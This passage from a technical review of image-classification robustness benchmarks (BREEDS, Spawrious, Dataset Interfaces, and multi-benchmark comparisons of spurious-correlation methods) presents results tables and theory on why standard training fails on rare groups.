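ImageNet's classes are already organised in WordNet, but WordNet groups words by meaning, not appearance. For example, umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings". Entries at the same depth can also differ greatly in breadth, as with the branch for dogs, which is 25 times as large as the one for cats. Some entries have several parents, and in one automatic grouping "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes.

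Santurkar and colleagues corrected the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract entries, moved others up or down, gave each entry a single parent, and dropped classes that did not fit. They do not say how many hours this took. Software then collected the superclasses at a chosen depth, drew the same number of classes for each, and randomly assigned half to training and half to testing.

#### The human baseline

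A test of this kind is unfair if the new classes don't look like they belong with the old ones. The researchers therefore showed crowd workers 20 training images from each of two superclasses, without naming the superclasses, and asked them to sort 12 new images between the two. The workers were only slightly less accurate on unseen classes than on familiar ones, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better with the corrected hierarchy than with groupings taken directly from WordNet.

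Testing people on the unseen classes cost only about $116, if each comparison was a single assignment. Each of the 86 superclasses was compared with three others, three workers did each comparison, and each worker received $0.15.

#### How much accuracy ERM loses

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues trained with ERM. The number in a task's name is the number of superclasses.

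| Task | ImageNet classes used | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | Drop in points | Unseen classes, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 260 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 240 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 68 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 104 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 76.6% |

The drop exceeds 30 points in three of the four tasks. Refitting the last layer on labelled images of the new classes recovers much of the loss, so the network had learned features useful for those classes too. The figures in the last column are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the learning rate for the refitting.

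These drops are not directly comparable with the human results, because the workers chose between two groups and the network chose among 13 to 30. When Santurkar and colleagues gave their best network the same two-way choices, it did better than people on familiar classes and worse on unseen ones. This is good evidence that the network generalises less well than people do. The drop also grew when the researchers put closely related classes on the same side of the split, which made the test classes more distantly related to the training classes.

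#### When the label changes its meaning

Some superclasses remain odd after the corrections. In Entity-30, a network learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and is then tested on buckeyes, corn and acorns as examples of fruit. "Footwear" includes knee pads. A network that doesn't label these objects as fruit or footwear is arguably not wrong.

Zhang and colleagues provide a way to state this problem precisely. Let $p_{\text{tr}}$ and $p_{\text{te}}$ be the distributions of training and test images, and let $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ be the rules that assign the correct label in each. If every error costs 1 and the classifier can be any function, their measures are

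$$M_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p_{\text{tr}}(x) - p_{\text{te}}(x)|\,dx$$

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min} = \min\Big\{ \Pr_{x \sim p_{\text{tr}}}[f_{\text{tr}}(x) \neq f_{\text{te}}(x)],\; \Pr_{x \sim p_{\text{te}}}[f_{\text{tr}}(x) \neq f_{\text{te}}(x)] \Big\}$$

$M_{\text{cov}}$ measures how much the pictures change between training and test. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$ measures how often the two labelling rules disagree, using the smaller of the training and test probabilities, and a companion measure uses the larger. Zhang and colleagues argue from theoretical bounds that a good test changes the pictures a lot and the labelling rule only a little. If "fruit" means sweet produce in training but includes acorns in the test, part of the lost accuracy comes from the change of rule. The human baseline suggests that this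 part is small on average, but workers who choose between two groups can often place an acorn correctly without thinking of it as a fruit.

BREEDS therefore takes little labour to build and gives a broad measure of how well a network classifies unfamiliar members of a class. It is less useful for finding out why the network failed, because unseen breeds differ from familiar ones in shape, colour and surroundings at once.

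### Spawrious: images from a prompt template

An image generator can produce rare combinations on request. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used one to make pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). The breed is the label and the background is the spurious attribute. The pipeline works as follows:

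1. A program fills in a text template with a fur colour, a breed, a pose, a location and a time of day. The template allows 72 combinations of colour, pose and time for each breed and location.
2. Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image generator from 2022, draws the picture.
3. A second model writes a caption for the picture.
4. The program keeps the picture only if the caption contains required keywords, such as "dog". The generator sometimes ignored part of the prompt and left the dog out.

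The result is 152,064 images across two families of tests, each with 3,168 images for every pair of breed and background. The prompt specifies the breed and background, so nobody has to label them.

In the one-to-one tests, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training set and 87% in another. In the remaining images, all four breeds share a background. At test time, each breed appears on a background that belonged to a different breed, except that the corgis in the medium test stand in snow, which no breed had in that test's training images. In the many-to-many tests, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two others, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test time. A rule that used only the background would be wrong on every test image in either family, except those of corgis in the medium one-to-one test.

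ERM reached 98–99% on new images mixed as in training. Its accuracy on the shifted tests was much lower:

| Network | One-to-one easy | One-to-one medium | One-to-one hard | Many-to-many easy | Many-to-many medium | Many-to-many hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

The classes are the same size throughout, so class imbalance cannot explain the failure here, though it could partly explain the failure on CelebA. In the hard one-to-one test, ERM often labelled dachshunds "labrador", which fits the background explanation because the test dachshunds stood in snow, the usual background for labradors in training.

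People still made several decisions by hand. Lynch and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of location and time of day and dropped those that were too simple. They then paired breeds with backgrounds, partly by random search, and graded the difficulty by how badly ERM did. As with CounterAnimal, this choice probably exaggerates how often that kind of model fails. The grades do not fully hold for other networks, as the ResNet-50 did better on the hard many-to-many test than on the medium one.

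Lynch and colleagues did not publish the computing time, and they do not report having people check the images. A caption containing "dog" does not confirm the breed. The many-to-many results give some indirect reassurance. The background there only narrows the answer to two breeds, so a network that reaches 98–99% must have learned consistent differences between them. But the generated dogs may still not look like the real breeds, and the generator may draw a corgi differently in snow than on a beach. If it does, some of the lost accuracy comes from changes in the dogs rather than the background.

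### Dataset Interfaces: matching an existing collection

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) give an example of an error that a generator can introduce. They tested whether an ImageNet-trained network could recognise plates in grass, and it was right on only 2% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The network failed mainly because of the plates rather than the grass, since Stable Diffusion's plates were almost always empty and plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

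Their remedy is to capture how each class looks in the original collection. They used Textual Inversion, which keeps the generator fixed and searches for an artificial word, stored as a vector, that best describes the training photographs of one class. They learned a word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A prompt can then combine the word for ImageNet's plates with "in the grass" or any other change.

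With pictures made this way, the network's accuracy fell from 90% on ordinary plates to 75% on plates in grass and 6% on empty plates. The researchers also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and these photographs supported the explanation. A developer who trusted the first result would have collected photographs of plates on lawns, even though the training set had too few empty plates.

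Generating pictures takes little labour, so many changes can be compared at once. Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures for 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, colour, style and accompanying objects, and ran many classifiers on them. Pictures "in the water" and "in studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average. But classifiers that did better on ordinary pictures also did considerably better on the water pictures and gained much less on the studio-lighting ones, a difference that a test of only one change could not have revealed.

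#### Filtering

The generator often failed to produce what the prompt asked for, so Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match the class or the change. The share that survived depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Pictures kept |
|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

The filter may introduce its own bias. For each class, the researchers set the threshold so that 80% of real ImageNet photographs would pass the object check. The unchanged generated pictures passed 92.6% of the time, which suggests that they are more typical of their class than real photographs. CounterAnimal showed that CLIP recognises animals less well against unusual backgrounds. A CLIP filter may therefore discard good pictures of the unusual combinations the test needs, and keep those in which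 the object is easiest to recognise.

#### What human checks can detect

Vendrow and colleagues asked crowd workers to select the pictures that contained the right object and, separately, those that showed the intended change. Five workers examined each grid of 48 pictures. On both questions, they selected the generated pictures more often than pictures from a Bing image search, and filtering improved the results further. Pictures retrieved from the LAION web collection showed the change about as often as the generated ones but lacked the object more often. This is good evidence that the generated pictures match their prompts.

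It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed. An empty plate on grass would pass both questions, because it is a plate and is on grass. A better safeguard is to generate pictures with no change and compare the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on real photographs. This would have exposed the problem with the plates, since the network did badly on Stable Diffusion's plates whatever the surroundings.

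Both projects used generators that are now old. A newer one that followed prompts more closely would produce fewer pictures without a dog, so the filter would discard fewer. Whether its plates had food on them would still depend on its training photographs, so realistic pictures alone don't rule out this kind of error.

In the 2025 and 2026 work covered earlier, researchers mostly used image generators more narrowly. The SpuriVerse team used artificial images to check cues it already suspected, while Luo and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues generated training images and kept the existing test sets. When only the training images are generated, a badly drawn image can make the trained network worse, but it cannot distort the test.

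## What happens when the same methods are run on every benchmark

Most of the results so far come from teams that trained their own networks with their own settings, often on their own version of a dataset. We can't tell from these results whether a method that does well on one benchmark also does well on others. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 20 training methods on 12 datasets, nine of images and three of text, in a single code base, training over 10,000 models.

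### The same procedure for every method

For each method and dataset, 16 random combinations of settings were tried, and the method was then retrained with three random seeds using the combination that did best on the validation data. This was done with group labels for both the training and validation images, for the validation images only, and for neither.

The main results use no group labels at all. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss of the worst class. The table compares ERM with the 16 other methods that have results in this setting. The median is calculated from the published scores.

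| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM, worst group | Median of the other 16 | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 74.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 54.1% | 61.8% |
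| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 71.1% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| NICO++ | Attribute and class imbalance, unseen subgroups | 35.0% | 30.9% | 38.0% |
| Living-17 | Unseen subgroups | 27.7% | 28.0% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | Unseen subgroups | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.2% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the ERM scores can't be used to rank the shifts by how harmful they are. A network that guesses at random is right half the time on Waterbirds but only one time in 60 on NICO++, which has 60 classes.

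### Gains on some shifts and not others

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance, but bring little improvement on attribute imbalance and none on unseen subgroups. All 16 methods beat ERM on Waterbirds, 12 did on CelebA, and only one did on MIMIC-CXR, by 0.1 points.

The experiment's design partly determines the result for unseen subgroups. Living-17 and the ImageNet backgrounds test have classes of equal size and no group labels, so a method that weights images by class size gives every image the same weight. Three such methods score exactly the same as ERM on both datasets. The conclusion is still plausible, because no weighting can emphasise images that are missing from the training set.

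The largest gain, on CheXpert, may be due more to a weak ERM baseline than to the methods. The longer-trained ERM network of To and colleagues reached 75.6%, almost the same as the best method in the table.

Their own method also improved accuracy on unseen subgroups. It keeps the features of an ERM network and replaces the final layer with 15 small classifiers. Each one stores a typical point, or prototype, for every class and labels an image by the nearest prototype. A penalty discourages the prototypes of a class from resembling one another, so the classifiers tend to rely on different features. Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 63.0% on Living-17 and slightly, from 86.4% to 88.1%, on the ImageNet backgrounds test.

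### Balancing the classifier or the features

The three methods with the highest average scores in the main results all train the features first and then refit only the final classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the best-known form of last-layer retraining, had the highest average, 66.2% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM.

To test the two parts of the network separately, Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor either normally or with balanced data, and did the same for the classifier. They balanced the data by either sampling the groups equally or weighting each image by the inverse of its group's size. Where they had no group labels, they used classes instead. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets for each kind of shift.

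| Kind of shift | Features balanced | Classifier balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen subgroups | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier clearly helps with spurious correlations and class imbalance. The paper also concludes that attribute imbalance requires better features, but a gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that.

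DFR's score of 89.0% on Waterbirds needs a qualification because the method normally refits the classifier on validation images, and Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in that set by hand. Sampling the two classes equally therefore balances all four groups, even without group labels. In the results To and colleagues list, adding group labels leaves DFR at 89.0% on Waterbirds but raises it from 73.7% to 86.3% on CelebA, where the validation set is skewed.

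### Choosing a model without group labels

Without group labels, a developer can still measure accuracy on the worst class. Yang and colleagues used six datasets to compare rules for when to stop training. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given, compared with 15.0 points for stopping at the highest overall accuracy. On CheXpert, where stopping at the highest overall accuracy did the most harm, the gap under the worst-class rule was only 0.4 points.

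The rule worked less well on CelebA, where it lost 5.0 points. Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so a 40-point fall in accuracy on them lowers accuracy on the blond class by 2.4 points. The rule probably helps because a network that predicts "blond" more often does better on both blond women and blond men. The rule could easily miss a failure confined to the men.

Worst-class accuracy is a good default when the rare group belongs to a rare class. It is less reassuring for small projects. Delzer and Bender argue that the usual benchmarks overestimate how robust correction methods would be in practice, because they have so many minority images for validation.

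### Pretraining and precision

The networks in the main experiments started from weights pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues also tried ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, and SWAG, which uses billions of photographs with hashtags. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently with each larger set. This agrees with the link between training-set size and worst-group accuracy that Sarridis and colleagues found in image-text models. But the larger sets are also more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer gave mixed results.

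Among the trained models, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher adjusted accuracy but lower precision on the worst class. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class.

An example with invented accuracies shows how this can happen. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. A classifier that is right on 80% of the blond people and 98% of the others labels 2,474 people "blond", and 86% of those labels are correct. If it is right on 90% of both groups, it finds 266 more blond people but mislabels 1,730 of the others, up from 346, and only 58% of its "blond" labels are correct. The medical equivalent would be a test that misses fewer patients but raises many more false alarms. Which classifier is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and worst-group accuracy does not measure that.

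### Do the benchmarks agree?

Bell and colleagues used these published scores to check whether the same methods do well on different benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

This reversal depends on which results one uses. The comparison uses the appendix tables in Yang and colleagues' paper. In the main results, without group labels, DFR is the best method on both datasets, and the correlation between the 17 methods' scores on the two datasets is about +0.4, or −0.1 if we leave out DFR.

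The NICO++ scores are also coarse. Three methods have the same average, 30.6%, which is what two runs at 33.3% and one at 25.0% would give. Two others scored 33.3% in all three runs. These scores suggest that the worst group has perhaps three or four test images. With 60 classes and six contexts, the 17,483 test images average about 49 per group, and some groups must be much smaller. A method's rank on NICO++ may therefore depend on one or two photographs. The comparison is good evidence that a high score on Waterbirds does not guarantee one elsewhere, but weak evidence that methods that help on Waterbirds do harm on NICO++.

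### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark that compares methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations:

- ERM must fail, meaning that its accuracy differs between groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
- The benchmark must separate the methods. They measure this by the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
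- The benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Mutual information between label and attribute is not enough, because it ignores whether a network can use the attribute. A network that sees only shades of grey, for example, can't exploit a correlation between colour and label. They therefore define a statistic $K$ that also depends on how easily the network learns the attribute and the label:

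$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the images and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same kind of network trained with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size. $K$ is high if reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable, which indicates that the spurious correlation accounted for much of the difficulty. The published values are presumably averages per image. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, $K = 1.32$ means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network does, for example about 75% instead of 20%.

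 For example, a label with a probability of 20% under ERM would have about 75% after reweighting.

A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, built to check $K$, had the same $K$ as the original, 1.32. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA raised $K$, and adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered it.

To test convergent validity, they plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. The last column below shows how much the correlation between methods' scores falls per unit of that difference, so higher is better. The two middle columns are in percentage points.

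| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

MetaShift passes narrowly. Whether a benchmark passes is a matter of judgement, because the paper gives no cut-offs and each slope comes from only a few other benchmarks.

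#### The ImageNet backgrounds test

The ImageNet backgrounds test comes from work by Kai Xiao and colleagues on how much networks rely on backgrounds. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and the version in the shared code base has 183,006 training and 4,050 test images.

This benchmark fails all three requirements. ERM is almost equally accurate on every group, so there is no real worst group to improve. The methods score within a few points of one another, and the benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks hardly depends on how similar they are to it.

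The dataset's $K$ of about zero does not show that backgrounds are harmless. The dataset has no group labels and its classes are the same size, so reweighting presumably gives every image the same weight. $K$ then has to be close to zero because the two networks in the formula are trained in the same way. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on well-defined groups. The dataset is a poor way to rank these methods, but it may still be useful for studying backgrounds.

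#### Using K to choose a method

They suggest that a developer calculate $K$ for a new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. On five of the eight datasets they tested, this did at least as well as both choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks and choosing the one with the best average over only the valid benchmarks.

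The rule scored about 0.3 points higher on average than the best method over all benchmarks, but about 0.5 lower than the best over valid benchmarks, mainly because it chose a method for MetaShift that scored 72.3% instead of 80.0%. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, and a developer who has those can compare several methods directly.

### Are the standard tests too simple?

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues object that Waterbirds and CelebA each have only two classes and one simple cue that networks learn very early in training. They trained over 5,000 models on these two datasets, on UrbanCars, and on two new datasets with four classes each.

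#### Cues that networks learn later

In SpuCoSun, one of the new datasets, the classifier has to identify the type of scene, such as residential or recreational, and an added object is the spurious cue. In the fast version, each class is paired with one kind of object, such as a golf ball for recreational scenes. In the slow version, the paired object varies, for example between a basketball, a golf ball and a tennis ball, so the cue takes longer to learn. The usual object appears in 98.5% of the training images of each class.

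The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three correction methods infer the groups from an ERM network, and the last three use group labels for the training images.

| Method | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.7% | 65.5% |
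| PDE | 66.0% | 67.6% |

The two kinds of method average about the same with the fast cue, but the methods that infer groups are about six points behind with the slow cue. Joshi and colleagues explain that these methods assume an early network relies almost entirely on the cue, so that its errors or outputs can be used to identify the minority groups. When the cue takes longer to learn, the network also uses core features from the start, and the inferred groups are less accurate. The researchers confirmed that more minority images ended up in the inferred majority groups. EIIL did not get worse, though, so the problem does not affect every such method.

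#### More groups and classes

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was also larger on datasets with more groups. Averaged over the eight correction methods, it was 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA, which have four groups each. It was 13 points on each of the two datasets with eight groups and 15 on SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups.

Part of this increase comes from measurement noise. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so the lowest of its 16 group accuracies could be about five points too low even if all the groups were equally easy. Joshi and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in other ways. Their results support testing on more varied data, but don't establish how much difficulty each extra group or class adds.

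The study also raises doubts about group DRO's advantage over equal sampling. Equal sampling had the higher worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets, including Waterbirds (88.1% against 85.7%), where Sagawa and colleagues had found group DRO better. Group DRO was slightly ahead on the fifth, CelebA.

Careful tuning raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM itself to 80.1% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% in the main results of Yang and colleagues. But the network's average accuracy on CelebA fell to 83.4%, below the 85.1% it would get by always answering "not blond".

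### Scores in late 2026

Published scores on the standard tests are now far above the original ERM results, but papers differ in what they mean by "no group labels". *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) infers the spurious attribute with the help of an image generator and then applies group DRO. The paper describes the method as free of group labels, but it chooses when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set.

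*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels at any stage. Its tree-shaped network sends the training images it misclassifies to a separate branch. On CelebA, 73% of blond men ended up in the branch for blond people who were hard to classify.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the strongest published results. CPT is a 2024 method that trains a small set of extra inputs to a pretrained network without changing the network itself.

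| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift, indoors and outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| CPT | Training or validation | 93.5% | 92.0% | 83.2% |
| To and colleagues, with labels | Validation | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Jo and colleagues | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Validation, for stopping | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
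| To and colleagues, without labels | None in training | 94.1% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | – |
| Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | – |

To and colleagues may have used group labels to tune even the version of their method that is described as not using them, since they say they chose settings by worst-group accuracy. Their method also trains its classifiers on validation images, so on Waterbirds it benefits from the hand-balanced backgrounds in those images. This probably explains why group labels make no difference there. On CelebA, the labels add about six points.

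The best CelebA scores are too close to rank. If blond men are still the worst group, the difference between 90.3% and 92.0% is three of 180 photographs. The scores without group labels are about five points lower, a larger gap, but still only about ten photographs. One of the web-trained models that Sarridis and colleagues tested reached 89.2% without training on CelebA, so a specialised method is no longer the only way to get a high score.

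MetaShift scores are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues report 79.1%, but the scores they list for earlier methods match those for the version with shelves, on which Yadav and colleagues report 81.7%. The smallest group in the indoor and outdoor version probably has about 75 test images, so even the eight-point gain that To and colleagues get from group labels is a difference of about six images.

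The baselines on that version also vary widely. Zhao and colleagues improved on their own ERM network, from 71.7% to 82.2%, but the ERM network of Yang and colleagues had already reached 82.1%.

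## Why standard training fails on rare groups

ERM networks failed on new images of blond men and of waterbirds on land even though they had fitted the training images of those groups. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same network.

### Memorising the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size. For CelebA, they trained ResNets of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they applied between 1 and 10,000 random projections to features from a fixed pretrained network and fitted a linear classifier to the result. They weighted each image by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, so all groups counted equally.

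| Dataset | Model | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest (width 1) | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Large enough to fit every image | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 projections | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit every image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

With the weighting, larger models were more accurate on average but less accurate on the worst group. Without it, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so using a smaller model does not fix the problem by itself.

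A large model can fit all its training images in either of two ways. It can use the spurious cue and memorise the exceptions, or use the core features and memorise the images where those features are unclear. One hypothesis is that training favours whichever way requires less memorising.

One of their simulations illustrates the trade-off. It had 3,000 points, each with 100 noisy core features and 100 much less noisy spurious ones, and the spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of the points. A model that uses the spurious features has to memorise the 300 exceptions. Given the noise level, even the best rule based on core features is wrong about 16% of the time, so a model that uses those has to memorise about 480 points. Relying on the spurious features therefore takes less memorisation, and the largest models got only about 45% right in the worst group, compared with 71.5% for the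 best small model. With groups of equal size, the spurious features would leave 1,500 exceptions, and the large models did best in that case.

To prove that this can happen, they used a simpler linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

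The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different images are almost perpendicular. The model can then memorise an image by putting weight along its noise vector, which barely affects the output for any other image. Among the linear classifiers that fit all the data with some room to spare, training leads to the one with the smallest squared weights. For $n$ images of which $n_{\min}$ are exceptions, and with positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, the two strategies cost

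$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

The amount a model must memorize grows with the number of exceptions if it uses the cue, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature. When the exceptions are rare enough and the cue is clean enough, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features, the weighted model's worst-group error can stay below one quarter.

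The theorem applies only when at most one image in 2,001 is an exception, whereas in Waterbirds one in twenty is. It proves that the mechanism exists, but the evidence that it operates at ordinary proportions comes only from the simulations and image experiments.

In the same analysis, weighting the rare images stops helping once a linear model can fit all the training images, because training then leads to the same classifier whatever the weights. Discarding common images does change the classifier, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer images to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, about ten points higher than the best small network trained on all the images with weighting.

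### A wider margin with the cue

A bird's appearance should determine whether it is a waterbird, so a network could in principle ignore the background. The memorisation argument does not cover this case, because it assumes that the core feature is noisy. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why ERM relies on a spurious cue even when the core feature is sufficient and easy to use.

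They studied the maximum-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches this classifier if a linear boundary can separate the classes. Suppose first that every training example falls on one of four points, one for each combination of bird and background, with a core score of $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds. The maximum-margin classifier then ignores the background, however rare some of the combinations are.

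Real birds are not all equally easy to recognise, and a large group is likely to include harder ones than a small group. In this invented example, the core score $c$ is positive for waterbirds, and the background score $b$ is $+2$ for water and $-2$ for land. The hardest waterbird on water has $c = 1$. The few waterbirds on land happen to be easy, and the hardest has $c = 4$. Landbirds mirror these values with the signs reversed. A classifier computes $w_1 c + w_2 b$ and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. To classify all these points with an output of at least 1 in the right direction, the weights must satisfy

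$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 4w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$$

The margin is $1/\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, so it is widest for the smallest weights that meet both conditions, which are $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.3$.

| | Core feature only (1, 0) | Maximum margin (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, hardest waterbird on water in training | 1 | 1 |
| Output, hardest waterbird on land in training | 4 | 1 |
| Margin | 1 | 2 |
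| Output, new waterbird on land with $c = 1$ | 1 (right) | −0.2 (wrong) |

Both classifiers get every training point right, and using the background doubles the margin. But the classifier that uses the background misclassifies any new waterbird on land with a core score below 1.5. If the training data had included a waterbird on land with $c = 1$, the second condition would have been $w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$, and the best weights would have been $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. The failure here depends on which exceptions are missing from the training set, and a small group is likely to lack the hard ones.

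The general result compares two sets of weights that use only the core features. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights that classify all the training data with an output of at least 1 in the right direction, let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest that do so for the exceptions alone, and let $r = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$. If the background score is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

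$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the exceptions are much easier to separate than the whole dataset, $r$ is close to 0 and the background gets a weight of nearly 1 or more. If the two are equally hard to separate, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound on that weight is 0. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required weights grew with the number of images on two standard image collections. They suspect, but did not prove, that this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder images.

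#### Stopping before the cue wears off

They identified a second problem, which occurs even with the four points. At the start of training, all images have similar losses, so the first step moves the weights towards the average of the features multiplied by their labels. If the background agrees with the label with probability $p$, this step increases the background's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, which is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.95. Later steps correct this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to the core feature therefore declines only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, it would take a million steps to fall to half its level at step 1,000.

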